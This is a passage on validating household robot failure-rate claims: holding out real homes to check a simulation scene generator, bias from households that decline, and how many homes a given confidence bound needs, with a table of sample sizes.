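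5. Compare the adjusted generator with the homes set aside, feature by feature and for important pairs of features, and apply a two-sample test to the whole. List every home that the generator could not have made. Run the policy both in generated houses and in copies of the homes set aside, and use the difference to estimate the distribution gap.
6. Take the robot to a random selection of the homes set aside, run the same task there and in the copies, and calculate the rectifier.

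Half the homes must be set aside for checking because a fitted generator will look accurate on the homes used to fit it. A program that only reproduced the 150 homes in its data would match them perfectly but could still omit the home next door to one of them. If the researchers correct a fault found in the check, they need new homes for the next check.

Refusals are probably the hardest part to fix. Suppose 40% of households take part and the robot fails in 1% of their homes, but it would fail in 3% of the homes that refuse, perhaps because people with very cluttered homes don't want visitors. The failure rate across all households is then 2.2%. Raking the participants to match a housing survey would help if the refusers mostly live in small flats, but not if they differ only in clutter, which the surveys don't measure. The protocol should therefore report the participation rate next to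 the failure rate.

### How many homes a claim needs

The simplest way to support a claim that a robot's failure rate is below some limit is to test the robot once in each of n randomly chosen homes and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. For a claim of at most 1% at 95% confidence, (0.99)^n has to be 5% or less, which takes 299 homes. A claim of at most 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995.

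These numbers are minimums because they are enough only if the robot never fails during the test. A robot that truly fails in 0.5% of homes meets the 1% claim but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 homes without a failure. A company that wanted an 80% chance of passing would have to test more homes and allow some failures.

| Claimed limit | Homes needed if no failures occur | Homes needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true rate is half the limit |
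|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,950, with up to 12 failures |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,500, with up to 12 failures |

At two homes a day, one team would need about 150 working days for 299 homes and about six years for 2,995. These sample sizes are also valid only if the homes are independent. Thirty flats with the same floor plan in one apartment block count as fewer than thirty homes.

Checking a generator takes at least as many real homes as testing the robot in them directly. In the bound p_R ≤ u + w · p_G, u is the share of real homes that the generator cannot make. If a tester finds that the generator could have made all of 299 randomly chosen real homes, u could still be 1%, which is the entire failure rate that a 1% claim allows. Showing that u is at most 0.5% takes 598 homes, and showing that it is at most 0.05%, for a 0.1% claim, takes about 5,990. The tester would still have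 to establish w and the fidelity gap.

Scanning a home is much cheaper than running real trials in it, because a person with a phone can make a scan in ten minutes. A company that improves its policy every month would have to repeat all its real trials each time, but it could reuse the same few hundred scanned homes to test every new policy, as long as it didn't train on them.

When failures are rare, paired trials still require a large real sample. Suppose the robot succeeds in 300 real homes and in the simulated copies of all 300. The share of homes in which it fails in reality but succeeds in simulation could still be as high as 1%, and running more simulations would not lower that limit. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 paired trials, as many real trials as it would need without a simulator.
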